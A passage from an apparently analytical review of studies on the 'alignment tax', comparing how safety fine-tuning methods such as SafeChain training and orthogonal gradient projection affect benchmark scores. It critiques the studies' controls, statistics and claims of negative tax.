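The MATH-500 taxes for R1-8B and s1.1-32B are nearly the same, but Jiang and colleagues say performance was preserved, while Huang and colleagues say it degraded. The unpaired 95% interval for R1-8B's tax is 3.4 ± 4.4 points, which includes no loss and a loss of nearly 8 points. Jiang and colleagues set no equivalence margin, so "preserves" has no definite meaning here. Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the other tests, since Jiang and colleagues included coding and Huang and colleagues included GPQA.

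The experiments also differ in ways that could matter:

- Huang and colleagues used 1,000 examples, all of them harmful requests. Jiang and colleagues used all 40,000, so more than half of their training data was ordinary help, which may have protected the models' abilities.
- Jiang and colleagues' models come from the same DeepSeek series as the model that wrote the safety data. So does DeepSeek32B, which lost little on GPQA in Huang and colleagues' experiment.
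- The models differ in size by a factor of four or more.

Huang and colleagues' experiment lacked a placebo, but one could be built from SafeChain itself, which contains 11,056 straightforward harmless requests. R1-70B answered all of them, and they passed the same filter as the harmful ones. An experimenter could choose 1,000 that match Huang and colleagues' 1,000 harmful examples in length and repeat their recipe. Each run would take about fifteen minutes on the same hardware, so eight placebo runs and eight aligned runs would take about four hours.

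Jiang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of how the source of the training answers affects the tax. With the same requests, training on GPT-3.5's answers cut LiveCodeBench scores by more than half, while training on R1-70B's answers (SafeChain) didn't lower them. But the models trained on GPT-3.5's answers were also safer. They responded safely to at least 95% of the requests in both safety tests, compared with 53% to 63% for the SafeChain models. We can't tell whether SafeChain's tax would stay small if its training were strong enough to reach 95%.

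Their claim therefore holds only for two small models from one family, which became moderately safer without a large drop in maths or coding scores. Huang and colleagues' results show that other models can lose more with a different recipe, but they don't refute this narrower claim.

### A method that removes part of each update

Sun and colleagues, who use the before-and-after formula, also propose a way to reduce the tax. They suspect that safety training harms general ability when its parameter updates move in directions that matter for that ability. Their method, orthogonal gradient projection, removes that part of each update.

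It works in three steps:

1. Take a small set of general examples, 200 on helpfulness and 200 on truthfulness, and compute the gradient of the loss on each set. A gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest.
2. Compute the gradient of the safety loss as usual.
3. Subtract from the safety gradient whatever part of it lies along the two general gradients, and update the model with the remainder.

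Suppose, in a model with only two parameters, that the safety gradient is (3, 4) and there is one general gradient, which points along the first axis. The method removes the 3 and updates the model with (0, 4). For a small step Δθ, the general loss changes by approximately

general gradient · Δθ

After the subtraction, the estimated change in general loss is zero because the step is perpendicular to the general gradient. The estimate gets less accurate as the parameters move, so the method recomputes the general gradients every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO. Sun and colleagues say the method protects the chosen general losses only locally and isn't guaranteed to preserve benchmark scores.

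They tested the method on two chat models that went through safety SFT and then DPO. Their summary measure, average gain, rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

This figure averages the relative changes in ten test scores, four of which measure safety, so it isn't an alignment tax. For the Qwen model without projection, one safety test, WildChat, accounts for about 31 of the 34 points, because refusals there rose from 16.0% to 65.8%. About 7.5 of the 8.8 points that projection added for Qwen come from SimpleQA, a hard test of factual knowledge. The chat model scored 3.33% on it before safety training, 0.53% after ordinary safety training and 3.03% with projection. The drop after ordinary safety training is only 2.8 percentage points, but it counts as an 84% relative loss.

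Sun and colleagues advise readers to rely on the individual scores, which make the calculation simpler. The table averages the four safety tests and the six other tests separately.

| Model and training | Safety average | Capability average | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before safety training | 55.8 | 56.9 | |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 88.4 | 51.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen, the same with projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 1.9 |
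| Llama before safety training | 62.7 | 49.3 | |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 79.7 | 43.1 | 6.3 |
| Llama, the same with projection | 80.0 | 47.9 | 1.4 |

The results with and without projection are better evidence for the method than the average gain, because the two versions are almost equally safe on average and projection removes most of the measured tax. One of the six capability tests, HHH, is the set of comparisons that Askell and colleagues wrote to measure alignment. Leaving it out raises Qwen's taxes to 6.1 points without projection and 2.3 with it, so projection still removes most of the tax.

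The size of the improvement is less certain. The paper reports no error bars, and some of its figures are inconsistent. What appears to be the same Qwen model, after SFT with projection, scores 89.97 on HHH in one table and 87.07 in another. Sun and colleagues also used the benchmarks they report to compare different intervals between recomputations. In the DPO experiments with Qwen, IFEval scores ranged from 59.89 to 63.40 across intervals. If they chose the interval by these results, the reported tax with projection is probably too low.

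Projection also lengthened the SFT run by about 60%, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes.

Sun and colleagues also compared projection with mixing 10,000 general examples into the safety data. Mixing weakened the alignment. After SFT on the mixture, the Llama model refused 14.4% of the WildChat requests, compared with 50.0% after SFT on safety data alone. The mixture isn't a capability-only control, which would train on the general examples without the safety data.

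In an extra experiment, Sun and colleagues replaced both sets of general examples with 200 school maths problems, and the Qwen model's SimpleQA score after SFT still recovered from 0.79% to 3.44%. Maths problems can't have taught it the missing facts, so safety training may have changed how the model answers short factual questions, for example by making it decline more of them, while leaving most of its knowledge intact.

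The results support the claim that projection reduces the before-and-after tax at roughly equal safety on two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Without a placebo, they can't show whether the method protects ability from the safety content or from fine-tuning on 10,000 short refusals written by another model, GPT-4o-mini. Damage from training on another model's text is a real possibility here.

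### Claims of a negative tax

A claim that alignment improved a model needs the same controls as a claim that it made the model worse. The SafeLoRA model that gained 20 points on science questions over its starting point still scored 9 points below plain LoRA, so the choice of control determined whether alignment appeared to help or hurt.

Leike gives human raters' preference for a small InstructGPT over the much larger GPT-3 as an example of a negative tax. The evidence for this preference is good. Ouyang and colleagues reported intervals for it, and labellers who had produced none of the training data agreed with those who had. Comparisons with the FLAN and T0 models also show that training on ordinary tasks didn't produce the same gain.

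RLHF trained the model to satisfy labellers' preferences, so those preferences measure alignment, and counting them as capability too would count the same improvement twice. Accuracy on tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, such as summaries, is a better candidate for a real gain. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of these cases and GPT-3 in 41%. But honesty was also a goal of the training, and the control is again the pretrained model, which hadn't learned to follow instructions.

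A model can also appear to gain on a benchmark where it scores near chance. After safety SFT and DPO without projection, Sun and colleagues' Llama model rose from 22.90% to 26.94% on GPQA, a tax of −4.0 points. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%, and the model was guessing, or close to it, both before and after. In the same run, its IFEval score fell from 67.28 to 43.25. Someone who reported only GPQA could claim that safety training improved the model's graduate-level science.

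Askell et al. and Jiang et al. reported larger coding gains, but neither study included a placebo. In Jiang et al.'s GPT-3.5 comparison, a very different set of answers produced nearly all of the HumanEval gain. None of these studies establishes that alignment content itself raises capability.

### What the other studies still support

Lin and colleagues measured capability throughout RLHF, so their evidence is good for the direction of the tax but not for its cause. They lacked a placebo run, which would be easy to add. In each round, it could fine-tune on the response that best shows a harmless habit instead of the one with the highest reward. If translation got worse in that run too, repeated fine-tuning on selected answers would be the likely cause.

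Huang and colleagues showed that a very short SFT run can remove much of a model's measured reasoning ability. They also suggest that the trade-off between safety and reasoning seems unavoidable when developers train for one and then the other. That goes beyond the evidence, because rewriting the refusals in the model's own words removed most of the loss of reasoning ability in a smaller model.

Tice and colleagues' results support the claim that adding documents about well-behaved AI to pretraining lowered average scores by a few points. Calling that average loss "minimal" is fair for some uses, but the word doesn't fit the 11-point losses on ARC Easy and PIQA. Because the study had one pretraining run per arm and no placebo documents, it can't reliably rank the methods or show what caused the losses.

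**Harmon and colleagues** use the widest range of tests, but their figures describe the effect of all post-training on finished models. The 10.8% of questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct lost is not a measure of the alignment tax, because instruction tuning taught the model much besides alignment.

**Yuan** has the best statistics of the nine. For its model and recipe, we can be confident that the loss on the router task was large and that any loss on extraction was small. The study can't show whether the preferences themselves caused the loss. Eight placebo runs with 549 pairs that teach a harmless preference would show whether they did, using about as much compute as the original eight.
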